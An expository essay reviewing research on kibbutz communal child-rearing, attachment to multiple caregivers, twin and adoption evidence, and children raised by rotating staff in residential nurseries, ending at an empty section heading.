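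The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops through a fixed series of stages, and his model guided a longer study, the *Israeli moral development study* (1978). It covers 92 young people born in kibbutzim or cities, whom researchers interviewed up to three times from 1969 onwards. *The Family, Justice and Delinquency*, a dissertation on the ethics of collective child-rearing, cites Kohlberg's work as part of its evidence that kibbutz children are more morally developed than children from nuclear families. Ziv and colleagues' larger comparison doesn't support so strong a claim.

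Some researchers still favour an explanation like Garbarino and Bronfenbrenner's. *Exposure to social varieties and moral judgment of Israeli adolescents* compared 1,328 young people in cities, kibbutzim and Arab settlements. It found differences that varied with age and sex, and attributed them to how many ways of life the adolescents had encountered. But to support such an explanation, researchers need to measure what the adolescents encountered as well as record where they lived. Shepherd compared open and closed social systems in a thesis critical of Bronfenbrenner's research programme, and acknowledged that he had inferred the process of socialisation without measuring it. He also treated presumed adult conventions as the moral standard, so his results concern conformity more than maturity of judgement.

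The kibbutz may also have been less uniform for a child than its ideology suggests. Metaplot and teachers expected discipline and achievement, while the parents' home was a place for affection and showing feelings. One researcher described the emotional and social codes of the two settings as entirely different. Moving between them every afternoon might have given a child some of the practice in comparing demands that Garbarino and Bronfenbrenner had in mind, even though everyone agreed about socialism, but no study has tested this.

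Snarey and Lydens (1990), in *Worker equality and adult development*, found that moral development was associated with education, occupation and class among North American workers and city workers in Israel, but not among kibbutz workers. Kibbutz society was unusually equal, so any moral strengths that kibbutz workers or their children had may owe as much to equality among adults as to child-rearing.

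The shared political ideology didn't last as well as the founders had hoped. In *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism*, Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2025) compared kibbutzim hit harder by an economic crisis with those hit less hard, and found that the crisis reduced support for left-wing parties. When kibbutzim later replaced equal sharing with market wages, their members' votes and economic attitudes moved further to the right. The study covers kibbutz members in general, not only those raised in children's houses, but it is evidence against the idea that a uniform upbringing fixes people's politics for life.

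### Age-mates as siblings

The kibbutz was also a famous test of a theory about incest. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together in early childhood later feel no sexual interest in each other, or feel disgust at the idea. Siblings normally grow up together, so this would prevent most inbreeding even if people didn't know who their relatives were. Kibbutz age-mates had bathed, eaten and slept side by side since infancy, but they were unrelated and nobody forbade them to marry.

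The sociologist Joseph Shepher, himself a kibbutz member, examined nearly 3,000 marriages among people who had grown up in kibbutzim. In 1971 he reported that only 14 were between members of the same age group, and that none of those couples had spent all of their first six years together. Aviezer and colleagues cite his work as a sign of how strongly the early group affected its members, who seem to have thought of each other as siblings.

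The number is less striking than it sounds. If a young woman had six male age-mates and chose a husband at random from 6,000 young men in the movement, she would pick an age-mate once in a thousand times. That would produce about three such marriages in Shepher's sample. People usually marry someone they have had a chance to know, which would raise the estimate. But many young people from kibbutzim met their partners in the army or elsewhere, and women often marry men a few years older, which would lower it. A better comparison would be with unrelated schoolfriends who knew each other equally well but had not shared a nursery.

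In 2009 Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai published interviews with 60 adults who had grown up in the communal system. Few reported any sexual aversion to their age-mates, and many remembered being attracted to them. Shor and Simchai attributed the lack of relationships largely to the cohesion of the group, in which a couple would have threatened everyone else's ties. In 2012 Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel reported results that favour Westermarck. The longer kibbutz-raised adults had lived with an age-mate of the opposite sex, the stronger their aversion to the idea of sex with that person, and the more willing they were to help him or her.

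The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions. Growing up together may weaken attraction without eliminating it in many people. Memories of adolescent feelings are also unreliable, and the way a researcher asks may affect how easily people report or deny disgust. The link Lieberman and Lobel found with time spent together is harder to explain by a general group norm, which should apply equally to everyone in the group. If they are right, the instincts people normally direct at siblings depend partly on who was around in childhood, and unrelated people can trigger them too.

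### Following the children up

Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran describe two explanations for the children's emotional reserve, which differ on whether it lasts. In the psychoanalytic model, growing up without continuous attachment figures has a lasting effect on personality. In the ecological model, the difficulties are a response to living in a kibbutz and fade once a young person leaves for the army at 18.

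The earliest long follow-up began in the 1950s, when the psychologist Albert Rabin compared kibbutz children with children from a moshav, a semi-communal village where families lived together. Kibbutz infants lagged in social and verbal development, but the lag had disappeared by age ten. A later study with a larger sample found no lag even in infancy. Twenty years after the first study, Rabin and Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi interviewed its subjects again. The two groups were very similar in education, achievements, how they functioned as spouses, and how much they identified with their parents. The kibbutz group seemed somewhat less able to form intimate friendships, but another team found that kibbutz-raised adults were as intimate with same-sex friends as city-raised adults were.

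A study of adolescents gives clearer evidence about timing. Scharf (2001), in *A "natural experiment" in childrearing ecologies and adolescents' attachment and separation representations*, gave the Adult Attachment Interview to 131 young people aged 16 to 18 and tested how they coped with imagined separations. Some had grown up in a city, some in kibbutzim with home sleeping and some in kibbutzim with communal sleeping. A fourth group had slept communally as small children but moved home before the age of six. Adolescents in the communal group were less likely than those in the other groups to have a secure-autonomous state of mind, and they coped less well with the imagined separations. Those who had moved home before six resembled those who had always slept at home.

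The children who moved had also spent nights in the children's house as infants, when earlier researchers found many insecure attachments, but they showed no visible effect ten or more years later. This counts against the view that the first year or two determines how children turn out. Either these children recovered or the years after six did much of the damage to those who stayed. The groups averaged only about 33 people, so a modest lasting effect could have gone undetected. Kibbutzim that closed their dormitories early may also have differed in other ways from those that kept them.

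*Ecology, childhood experiences, and adult attachment styles of women in the kibbutz* (Sharabany, Mayseless and colleagues, 2001) found no difference in attachment security even between mothers raised communally and mothers raised with family sleeping. It compared three groups among 152 mothers of school-age children. The first had grown up communally and were raising their children the same way, the second had grown up communally but had their children sleep at home, and the third had known only family sleeping in both generations. The researchers had expected the third group to be the most secure. Women who remembered having people available to them as children tended to be more secure, and the three groups reported this equally often. Women still viewed communal sleeping negatively.

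Age may explain the contrast with Scharf's adolescents, as the ecological model would predict. But Scharf used the Adult Attachment Interview, while Sharabany and colleagues asked women to report their own attachment styles, so women who had learned to play down distress may have appeared secure. Sharabany and colleagues also studied only mothers, so they may have missed some of the people who found close relationships hardest.

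Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran's survey reached much further into adult life, covering people aged 30 to 79. Of these, 735 had slept communally as children and 450 had not grown up on a kibbutz. They rated themselves on attachment, self-esteem and "trait emotional intelligence", which is how well people believe they understand, express and manage emotions. The kibbutz group scored slightly lower on emotional intelligence (3.75 against 3.83 out of 5) and on comfort with closeness (3.40 against 3.53). Each gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen person from outside the kibbutz would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the kibbutz group about 56% of the time. The gap in non-verbal communication was larger, at about a third of a standard deviation. The groups did not differ significantly in attachment anxiety, avoidance or comfort with depending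 on others.

The average differences were small, but a minority fared worse. When the researchers divided the whole sample into fifths by self-esteem, the kibbutz group scored significantly worse on both emotional intelligence and closeness only in the lowest fifth. Among the most anxious fifth, upbringing accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in closeness, compared with about 1 per cent in the whole sample. Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran suggest that some children were less resilient and suffered more from limited social options, reduced parental support and ideological pressure.

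That is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it. Low self-esteem and anxiety may result from childhood, so the "vulnerable" adults may have been hurt by their childhood rather than fragile to begin with. The team also made 35 comparisons between subgroups, and the results don't all fit a sensible pattern. For instance, among the least anxious fifth, kibbutz-raised adults rated their emotional intelligence higher than other adults rated theirs, but in the next fifth they rated it lower.

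The comparison group is another problem. The researchers excluded 78 people who had grown up on a kibbutz but slept at home, because they did not fit the design. Including them could have helped separate the effect of sleeping communally from the effect of kibbutz life in general.

### What happened at school

In *The Nature versus Nurture Debate and the Direct Effect of Parental Influence*, the economists Ebenstein, Gould and colleagues (2019) used government records instead of questionnaires to trace 36,369 kibbutz children born between 1974 and 1993. They also asked 264 kibbutzim when they had closed their children's houses. They could then compare children born in the same kibbutz before and after closure, which rules out stable differences between kibbutzim. About two-thirds of the children qualified for higher education.

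On average, being born into a children's house made almost no difference to that result. But it helped children whose parents had little schooling and held back those whose parents had a lot. The estimates imply that it made no difference when both parents had about 14 years of education. If both had 12 years, the children's house raised a child's chance of qualifying by about 2 percentage points, and if both had 16, it lowered it by about as much. The longer children spent in the house, the less their parents' education mattered. For children who grew up entirely at home, each extra year of parental schooling added about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of qualifying, compared with 1 point for those who spent their whole childhood in the house.

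Gilboa (2004), in *Kibbutz Education*, found a similar advantage when he compared kibbutzim with cities. Children whose parents had 12 years of schooling or less got grades a quarter of a standard deviation higher in kibbutzim, while children of better-educated parents did equally well in both. The kibbutz invested the same resources in every child, so the gap could reflect money as well as upbringing. Ebenstein and colleagues' comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of time with parents.

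Age-mates seem to have gained some of the influence that parents lost. Among boys born into a children's house, a 10-point rise in the share of their age group who qualified went with a 4.3-point rise in a boy's own chance, compared with 3.1 points for boys born after the houses closed. For girls, the figures were 3.6 and 2.6 points. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, but the weakening of parental influence is. Children in one house also shared a metapelet, and Ebenstein and colleagues acknowledge that her influence could make age-mates' results look alike. Still, children's prospects in these records depended less on who their parents were, so communal upbringing did some of what its founders wanted.

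### The people who remember the nights

*A century of childhood, parenting, and family life in the kibbutz* (2010) reports that objective studies found little difference in how people raised in the children's houses turned out, but that qualitative studies found significant scars in adulthood, especially among women. It also reports that mothers expressed regret, most openly in therapy. Memoirs tend to be heroic and entertaining, while most of the fiction is painful.

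Each kind of evidence overrepresents some people. Therapists see people unhappy enough to seek help, and a patient who spends years talking about childhood may come to blame it for troubles with other causes. Palti found her 30 interviewees by asking participants to recommend others, which tends to select people who know each other and may share a view of the past. Four of the 30 had slept at home. She acknowledges that memories change over time and that people reinterpret their childhood from their present point of view.

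Surveys have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran recruited many participants through Facebook groups for people raised on kibbutzim and through other participants. They argue that 735 people are enough to represent the communally raised population, but a large sample of volunteers can still be biased. People may join such groups because they have fond memories or want to air grievances, while those who want nothing more to do with the kibbutz probably never saw the questionnaire. And if communal sleeping taught some children to hide their distress, their ratings of their own feelings will understate the harm.

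Nachshon Goltz, who described his lasting trauma in The Jewish Independent's *From kibbutz to Perth*, says that only two or three of the 18 children in his year group still live on the kibbutz. He believes the others left because they refused to raise children as their parents had raised them. Some may have left for that reason, but the kibbutzim also went through a severe economic crisis, and ambitious members could earn more elsewhere, so the number who left is a poor measure of how many were unhappy as children.

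The averages and the painful memories can both be accurate. A survey of jobs, marriages and attachment styles doesn't measure how it felt to wake at night with no parent in the building, and someone who was terrified at four may be happily married at forty. Palti cites an earlier study of women's life stories in which the same women alternated between two accounts of their childhood, a happy one in the language of the kibbutz and an unhappy one in the language of psychology.

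## When a child has several caregivers, whose influence counts?

A baby can be secure with its father and insecure with its mother. In the kibbutz study that Sagi, Lamb and colleagues published in 1985, an infant's classification with one caregiver did not reliably predict its classification with another. Van IJzendoorn, Sagi and Lambermon (1992), in *The Multiple Caretaker Paradox*, pointed out that this makes it hard to say how attachment affects a child later on. Suppose a secure attachment to the mother helps a child get on with other children, but the same child is insecurely attached to its metapelet (caregiver). It would be odd if the insecure attachment made the child get on badly with other children, and just as odd if it helped.

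The mismatches do suggest that attachment is more than temperament. In *Attachment Classification from the Perspective of Infant-Caregiver Relationships and Infant Temperament*, Sroufe (1985) used them to argue against researchers who attributed secure and anxious patterns largely to inborn differences, since an easygoing baby should be easygoing with everybody. Later work found that temperament still plays a small part. *Attachment Relationship Quality With Mothers and Fathers and Child Temperament* (2024) found that children prone to negative emotion were slightly more likely to have ambivalent attachments to both parents. An infant's attachments to its mother and father also match a little more often than they would by chance. Aviezer and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to marry partners who think about attachment as they do, and because parents copy each other. Neither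 explanation is likely to apply to a metapelet.

### Four models

Van IJzendoorn and colleagues compared four accounts of how a child's attachments combine. The accounts differ, for example, on how well a kibbutz girl should be doing at age five if she is secure with her father and her metapelet (caregiver) but insecure with her mother.

| Model | Whose relationship matters | How the girl should do |
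|---|---|---|
| One main figure (monotropy) | The mother's, almost alone | As badly as a child who is insecure with all three |
| Hierarchy | The mother's most, the others' somewhat | Better than that child, but worse than a child whose only insecure tie is to the father |
| Independence | Each caregiver's, in the setting that caregiver shares with the child | Well in the children's house, less well in whatever she does with her mother |
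| Integration | All of them together | Better than a child with one secure tie or none, worse than a child with three, whichever tie is the insecure one |

Bowlby expected one figure to dominate for two reasons. He thought that stable, predictable care made a child more secure, and that children under about three could not keep in mind that an absent caregiver was still available. On this view, every separation from the mother added to the harm. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues replied that a child who leaves its mother for the morning may be going to its father or a familiar metapelet, and so still has someone to turn to.

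Some early findings supported a hierarchy. Infants attached to both parents tended to choose the mother when they were distressed. In work by Mary Main and colleagues, attachments to both parents together predicted a child's behavior at the time better than attachment to the mother alone, but attachment to the mother better predicted attachment at age six. Kibbutz infants, however, showed no preference for either parent when observed at home between 8 and 16 months, perhaps because neither was the main caregiver or because kibbutz fathers spent more time with their babies than city fathers did. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues suspected that nights mattered here too. Among the Efe, a forager people of central Africa, many women care for a baby by day but only its mother does so at night, and by 12 months the baby's primary attachment is to her.

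### Attachment to paid caregivers

An infant might know its metapelet well without being attached to her. To test whether infants become attached to professional caregivers, van IJzendoorn and colleagues combined the kibbutz data with a Dutch study of 80 one-year-olds whose parents both worked. If they do, infants should treat these caregivers differently from strangers, and few should behave in ways that coders could not classify. These attachments should also differ from the infants' attachments to their parents, depend on how sensitive the caregiver was, and predict something about the child later.

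The results mostly met these conditions. In the Dutch study, caregivers whose infants were secure with them had responded more sensitively during free play. The kibbutz study did not measure the sensitivity of the metaplot. The caregivers in both countries had looked after the infants for at least three months and had given fairly good care, so the results may not apply to a day nursery where care is poor or caregivers change every week.

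A 2006 meta-analysis by Lieselotte Ahnert, Martin Pinquart and Michael Lamb combined 40 studies of 2,867 children in child care. Children were more often secure with caregivers who worked in a home than with those in a centre, and girls were more often secure than boys. In larger groups, a caregiver's sensitivity to an individual child barely predicted whether that child was secure with her. Her sensitivity to the group as a whole was a better predictor. One possible reason is that a caregiver with eight toddlers cannot answer each one promptly, but can still notice when the group is tired or a quarrel is starting. A parent and a nursery worker may therefore earn a child's trust in somewhat different ways.

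But these studies mainly concern how such attachments form. To learn whether they matter later, researchers have to follow the children up.

### The kibbutz infants at five

*Infant-Adult Attachments on the Kibbutz and Their Relation to Socioemotional Development* (Oppenheim, Sagi and Lamb, 1988) followed up 59 of the infants from the 1985 study at age five. Those who had been secure with their metapelet were more empathic, dominant, purposeful, achievement-oriented and independent than those who had been ambivalent with her. They also expressed their impulses and feelings more freely. Too few infants had been avoidant for a separate comparison. Attachment to the mother or the father predicted none of these things.

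By then the children had new metaplot, who supplied many of the ratings along with the kindergarten teachers, so the original metapelet's fondness for a child can't explain the result. Temperament is a poor explanation too, because a fearful baby who clung to its metapelet should also have clung to its parents, and its attachment to them should then have predicted the same traits.

The result fits the independence model, but the study's design favored that model. The researchers measured everything in the children's house, where the infants had known their metaplot, so they could not have seen whether a secure tie to the mother made a child more open or cooperative at home.

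Four years later, van IJzendoorn and colleagues analysed the same follow-up differently. They scored each child's whole network from 1, for three insecure attachments, to 4, for three secure ones. They scored the two parents together from 1 to 3, and the mother alone from 1 to 4, with several grades of security. The girl in the example would get 1 out of 4 for her mother, 2 out of 3 for her parents and 3 out of 4 for her network.

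The network score was significantly related to eight outcomes: IQ, empathy, independence, dominance, goal-directed behaviour, resilience (coping flexibly with problems), control of impulses, and the ability to ignore distractions. The score for both parents was significantly related to five of these, and the score for the mother alone to none. Allowing for IQ made little difference to the other links. With 59 children, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant on the usual two-tailed test, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences between children. Links detected in small studies also tend to look stronger than they are.

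Van IJzendoorn and colleagues took this as support for integration, but admitted that they could not firmly rule out independence. The case for integration is weaker than the count of eight, five and none suggests. Adding the metapelet to the two parents brought in three outcomes: empathy, dominance and impulse control. All three were already on the 1988 list of outcomes that attachment to the metapelet predicted by itself, so the independence model explains this improvement equally well.

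The five outcomes linked to both parents are better evidence, since the researchers measured them outside the home. But small, separate influences from each parent could add up to this pattern, without the child merging the two relationships into a general view of people. Suppose security with the mother and security with the father are unrelated to each other, and each has a correlation of 0.20 with some outcome. Neither correlation would be significant among 59 children, but the sum of the two security scores would have a correlation of 0.20 × √2, or 0.28, which would be significant. The study's failure to find a link with the mother also doesn't prove that she had no influence, since a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.25 about half the time.

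All these children had also slept in the children's house. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues suggest that the mothers' absence at night may have given other people more influence, so mothers may matter more in other settings.

The Dutch children, 68 of whom returned about two years after the first tests, showed weaker links. The network score was related to their general development and to how autonomously they behaved in preschool, while the score for the mother was related only to autonomy. No score predicted resilience or impulse control, but Dutch parents had rated these traits, whereas the kibbutz raters were staff who could compare each child with many others. Children who had been avoidant with their Dutch caregiver were more aggressive and more independent in preschool than those who had been secure with her. On the kibbutz, secure children were more independent than ambivalent ones.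 Children may act independently out of confidence or out of a habit of not asking for help.

### Mothers and fathers in larger samples

In *Configurations of mother-child and father-child attachment*, Dagan, Schuengel and colleagues (2021) pooled the original data from nine small studies of 1,097 children. The data covered only mothers and fathers, not other caregivers. Parents rated the children's internalising problems, such as anxiety and low mood, and externalising problems, such as aggression, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

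Children secure with both parents averaged 48.1 on internalising problems. Those secure only with the mother averaged 49.7, those secure only with the father 49.9, and those secure with neither 49.6. Children with one insecure attachment scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than children with none (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.32). In a randomly chosen pair, one from each of these two groups, the child with the insecure attachment would have the higher score about 55 per cent of the time. Children with two insecure attachments scored no higher on average than children with one. For the girl in the example, this would mean that her secure attachment to her father had not made up for her insecure attachment to her mother.

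For externalising problems, by contrast, security made no clear difference, but the 33 children disorganised with both parents averaged 53.7, while those disorganised with only one averaged between 50 and 51. The gap between these 33 children and all the others was 0.47 standard deviations, with a wide interval of 0.13 to 0.82. One organised attachment seemed to be enough to protect a child from externalising problems. Dagan and colleagues offer possible reasons why children might need two secure attachments for protection against one kind of problem but only one organised attachment for the other. But the results varied with which parent did the rating and how the researchers handled missing data, and I think 33 children are too few to support a theory.

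The more useful comparison is between children who were secure with only one parent. Those secure only with their mother did no better than those secure only with their father. For internalising problems, any difference was probably smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. The data on externalising problems were inconclusive, but children secure only with their mother had slightly more of them, which is the opposite of what the hierarchy model predicts. Dagan, Schuengel and colleagues (2024), in *Configurations of mother–child and father–child attachment relationships*, found a similar pattern for language in a pooled sample of 719 children. Children secure with both parents had better language than those secure with one or neither, by 0.26 standard deviations. If a child was secure with only one parent, it did not matter which.

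A smaller study, *What accounts for multifinality of the pathways from family ecological adversity*, had a different result. It examined whether secure attachment protects children in difficult circumstances from later antisocial behaviour. Attachment to the father had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for attachment to the mother, though they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect one. A combined score for both parents did show a protective effect.

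Monotropy has the least support, since a child's relationship with the mother does not predict development better than the child's relationships with other caregivers. A steep hierarchy between mothers and fathers also looks unlikely, at least in the educated, mostly white, two-parent families that dominate the pooled data. The evidence has not yet settled whether independence or integration is the better model. VU Amsterdam's *Research on attachment within families* lists three pooled analyses from this collaboration, all of them about mothers and fathers, who nearly always share a home. To distinguish the two models, researchers would need to observe children with a parent and an outside caregiver, and measure the same behaviour at home and in care.

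### The argument from twins and adoption

Parents usually give a child its genes as well as its upbringing. An anxious mother may have an anxious child because of how she treats it, or because the child inherited her disposition. The kibbutz follow-up partly avoids this problem because a metapelet was seldom a relative, but most attachment research does not.

Twin studies try to separate the effects of genes and family. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, but both kinds grow up in the same family. If the effects of genes and family add up, doubling the correlation between fraternal twins and subtracting the correlation between identical twins gives the share of variation that comes from the family environment siblings share. On a personality scale, adult identical twins typically correlate at about 0.46 and fraternal twins at about 0.23. Twice 0.23 minus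 0.46 is zero, so by this estimate the shared family environment accounts for none of the variation. Genes account for about 46 per cent, and the remaining 54 per cent comes from experiences that siblings don't share and from measurement error.

Studies with other designs have had similar results. Thomas Bouchard's Minnesota study of twins raised apart found that identical twins from different homes were about as alike in personality as those from the same home. Adopted children who grow up together but share no genes hardly resemble each other in personality as adults. If parents' warmth or strictness had a large and uniform effect on personality, it should have shown up in all three designs.

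Attachment follows a similar course. Bokhorst and colleagues (2003) studied 157 pairs of infant twins and attributed 52 per cent of the variation in attachment security to the environment the twins shared, and almost none to genes. Fearon and colleagues (2014) interviewed 15-year-old twins and attributed about 40 per cent of the variation to genes, and very little to the shared environment. The home clearly affects how a one-year-old behaves with its mother, but that effect may not last.

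Judith Rich Harris, an American writer on psychology, built a theory on such findings in a 1995 paper and in her book *The Nurture Assumption* (1998). She argued that children learn separately how to behave in each setting, and that what they learn at home mostly stays there. A boy whose older brother bullies him need not be timid at school. Outside the home, she argued, children take on the ways of their peer group and carry them into adult life. Her favourite example was that the children of immigrants grow up speaking with the accent of their friends.

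The first half of her theory is close to the independence model and fits the 1988 kibbutz result well. A metapelet ran the group where a child spent the day, so her influence is hard to separate from that of the child's peers. The second half of the theory has less support. Peers can't explain all the variation left over after genes and the shared home, because twins often have the same friends and much of that variation is error or chance. Turkheimer and Waldron (2000) reviewed studies that directly measured differences in siblings' experiences. Differences in how parents treated them typically explained about 2 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and differences in their peers and teachers explained about 5 per cent.

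Peers also had the stronger link in *A Prospective Longitudinal Study* (Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues, 2025), which followed 705 people from infancy to about age 30. The early relationship with the mother explained about 3 per cent of the differences in how anxious or avoidant people were in close relationships as adults. Childhood friendships explained 10 to 11 per cent of the differences in how far they avoided closeness with friends and partners. But this may not reflect the friends' influence, because a child who is easy to like will tend to have good friendships at both ten and thirty. Harris's theory was also more about groups than pairs of friends. And the small link with the mother extended to best friends and romantic partners, which counts somewhat against the claim that what children learn at home affects only how they behave there.

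### What ordinary families leave out

The usual reply to Harris is that twin and adoption studies describe only the families in their samples. Nearly all the children in those families had one or two parents who stayed for years and cared for them tolerably well. If every child in a sample has a continuous caregiver, having one explains none of the differences between the children, however much they depend on it.

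The same is true when an extreme upbringing is merely rare. Suppose one child in a thousand grows up in an institution, and that this lowers some ability by a full standard deviation, which is a large effect. It would then account for about 0.001 × 0.999 × 1², or a tenth of one per cent, of the variation in the whole population, which is too little for a twin study to detect.

Adoption agencies screen families, so critics long suspected that adoption studies understate the influence of the home by leaving out bad homes. McGue and colleagues (2007) tested this and found that adoptive families did vary less in some respects, but this made no noticeable difference to how closely adopted siblings resembled each other. Within the range from adequate to excellent parents, the home's effects on personality do seem to be small.

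Caregivers might also shape things other than personality. Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been as children. The shared environment explained about 56 per cent of the differences in religiousness in childhood and 18 per cent in adulthood. Even the adult figure was well above the one for personality. The kibbutz founders cared more about values than about temperament, so they were perhaps right to think upbringing mattered.

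Ebenstein and colleagues also found in school records that parents' education mattered less the longer a child had lived in the children's house, which suggests that a family's influence depends on the caregiving arrangement. They compared children within each kibbutz, so genetic differences between parents are an unlikely explanation. A twin study done entirely before or entirely after the houses closed would have missed this effect.

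The psychologist Sandra Scarr, one of the firmest defenders of the genetic argument, made an exception for children whose surroundings fall outside the normal range for the species, such as neglected or abused children. Few attachment researchers would object, though many would define the normal range more narrowly than Scarr did. Kibbutz children saw their parents every afternoon, had familiar metaplot during the day and kept the same age-mates for years. Except at night, most of them probably lived within the normal range, and the small average differences that Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran found in adults are about what either side would expect.

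## What do children raised by shift staff in residential care lose?

Homes where shift staff raise infants lie well outside the range of families that twin and adoption studies cover. *Children in Institutional Care*, by van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues, combines many accounts to describe a typical home. A ward holds 9 to 16 children of about the same age, with at least eight children per adult. Staff may work for 24 hours and then have three days off, so even a caregiver who always returns to the same ward is there only one day in four. Many don't always return to the same ward, and some take holidays of up to two months, during which substitutes fill in. The children also move, "graduating" to a new group as often as two or three times in their first few years. By 19 months, a child may have had 50 to 100 caregivers.

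These caregivers spend most of their time feeding, changing, bathing and cleaning, usually in a businesslike way. At the Metera Babies Centre in Athens, twelve caregivers looked after each group of twelve infants, but because they worked 24-hour shifts, each had four to six infants at a time. The infants spent 17½ hours a day in bed.

The psychologist Megan Gunnar distinguishes three kinds of residential home: those that fail to meet any of children's needs, including food and health care; those that feed children well but give them little stimulation or affection; and those that provide everything except lasting relationships with the same caregivers. Most research has studied the worse homes.

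### Growth, intelligence and attachment

The largest review is a *Lancet* Commission report by van IJzendoorn, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues (2020), *Institutionalisation and deinstitutionalisation of children 1*. It pools 308 studies of more than 100,000 children, almost half of whom had lived in an institution. The table gives the gap between institution children and others in standard deviations (Hedges' g). The last column gives the share of institution children who fall below the comparison group's average, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

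| Domain | Studies | Gap (95 per cent confidence interval) | Share below the comparison average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head circumference, a rough guide to brain growth | 20 | 1.44 (1.02 to 1.85) | 93% |
| Height and weight | 55 | 1.18 (0.98 to 1.38) | 88% |
| Cognition | 116 | 0.81 (0.68 to 0.94) | 79% |
| Attention | 28 | 0.50 (0.23 to 0.77) | 69% |
| Socioemotional development | 146 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) | 63% |
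| Physical health | 46 | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) | 61% |

The gap in cognition is equivalent to about 12 IQ points. Results varied greatly between studies, so these averages don't describe any particular kind of home. Few studies had the data to adjust for premature birth, drinking in pregnancy and other risks that came before the child entered the institution.

Surprisingly, children without a continuous caregiver fall further behind in height than in their feelings and relationships. The review *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* concludes instead that the greatest deficits are in social and emotional behaviour. The disagreement is partly about measurement. Most of the studies behind the figure of 0.32 used standard questionnaires, in which parents or caregivers report common troubles such as anxiety and aggression. *Specificity and heterogeneity in children's responses to profound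 institutional privation* compared 165 children adopted from Romania with 52 children adopted within Britain. Attachment problems, overactivity, poor attention, low cognitive scores and autistic-like behaviour were linked to time in an institution, but emotional difficulties and conduct problems were not, so a questionnaire about those two would miss much of what was wrong.

When researchers measured attachment directly, the gap was much larger. In 11 studies of 471 children in institutions, 24 per cent were secure with their closest caregiver, compared with a norm of 62 per cent. Another 57 per cent were disorganised or impossible to classify, compared with a norm of 15 per cent. Both gaps are smaller but still large when measured against the more recent norms given earlier, which come from some 20,000 Strange Situations.

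It isn't clear what these classifications mean in an institution. The Strange Situation was designed for infants who already have an attachment, and some of these children may not have had one. In Bucharest, Charles Zeanah and colleagues (2005) also rated how fully each child had formed any attachment. All the children living with their own families got the top rating, but only about 3 per cent of those in institutions did. Calling many of the rest "insecure" probably overstates how much of a relationship they had.

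### Tizard's London nurseries

In the 1960s the British psychologist Barbara Tizard began studying residential nurseries in London that came close to Gunnar's best category. *Adoption: A Second Chance* (1977) describes nurseries with pleasant buildings and plenty of staff, where the children lived in small groups and had plenty of books and toys. Adults read to them every day, took them shopping and on bus rides, and sometimes took them home for the weekend.

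But the adults kept changing. Student nurses trained at a nursery for three years and often moved from group to group. The nurseries also discouraged close relationships between staff and children, though some gave each child a "special nurse". By the age of two, a child had been looked after by an average of 24 caregivers who each stayed for at least a week. By four and a half, the average was about 50.

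Tizard followed 65 children who had entered a nursery before they were four months old and stayed until at least two. At two they were slightly behind intellectually, and they were clingy and shy. By four and a half, 24 had gone to adoptive families, 15 had returned to a natural parent and 26 were still in residential care. The children still in care had an average IQ of about 105, compared with 115 for the adopted children and 100 for those who had returned to a parent. The adopted and returned children had started level.

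In a related study of 85 nursery children, Tizard and colleagues found that average scores for understanding speech were also normal. Scores were higher where staff talked to children more informatively, which they tended to do when they could run their own group without constant instructions from a matron. Rapid turnover therefore doesn't have to lower intelligence or delay language, at least if whoever is on duty talks and reads to the children. The low scores in most institutions are probably due more to children having no one to talk to than to turnover.

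The nurseries did much worse at providing attachments. Staff said that 18 of the 26 children still in care at four and a half did not care deeply about anyone. Eight of these were withdrawn and unresponsive, and ten sought attention from any adult, including strangers. The other eight children had a preferred caregiver. Although 26 children is a small sample on which to base a diagnosis, Kay, Green and Sharma (2016) note in *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood* that these two patterns, withdrawal and indiscriminate sociability, became the basis of the psychiatric diagnosis of attachment disorder.

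### What happened after the nursery

Most of the adopted children became attached to their new parents, even though they had spent at least two years without a lasting caregiver. The children returned to their natural parents did less well. At eight, about half had a close mutual attachment with their parent, and two-thirds had seen a doctor or psychiatrist about their behaviour. Both groups came from the same nurseries, so the difference probably reflects what happened after they left. The adoptive parents had badly wanted a child and spent a lot of time with it. Many of the natural parents were poor, had other young children, and had hesitated for years before taking the child back.

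The difficulties the two groups shared are more likely to come from the nursery. At eight, both tended to seek attention from teachers and strangers, and to get on less well with children their own age than with younger ones. Jill Hodges and Tizard saw many of them again at 16. Most of the adopted teenagers were still close to their parents, while the restored ones were less close to theirs. But both groups were still more eager for adults' attention than other teenagers, had more trouble with their peers, and were less likely to have a special friend or confide in one.

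This is almost the reverse of the kibbutz, where children got on well in a group. This may be because kibbutz children had the same age-mates for years, while nursery children kept losing playmates as well as nurses. Anna Freud and Sophie Dann described six small orphans who were fiercely attached to one another, having survived a Nazi camp together while the adults around them changed. Tizard, who knew of this case, wondered whether her nursery children had trouble with peers because the staff had encouraged them to look to adults instead.

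All the nursery children had also started life in difficult circumstances. Nearly all had unmarried mothers, at a time when that carried a heavy stigma, and most of the parents had complicated problems. Penny Roy addressed this in *Does the type of care matter* by comparing two groups of English children who had entered care before their first birthday. Nineteen lived in group homes and 19 had stayed with one foster family throughout, and the two groups' birth parents had similarly high rates of mental illness and social problems. At about six and a half, the group-home children were much more inattentive and overactive than the foster children, according to teachers' ratings and Roy's classroom observations. Differences in family background are unlikely to explain this. But Roy chose foster children whose placements had lasted, and placements are less likely to last for difficult children,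 so the comparison may make foster care look better than it is.

### Friendly with everyone

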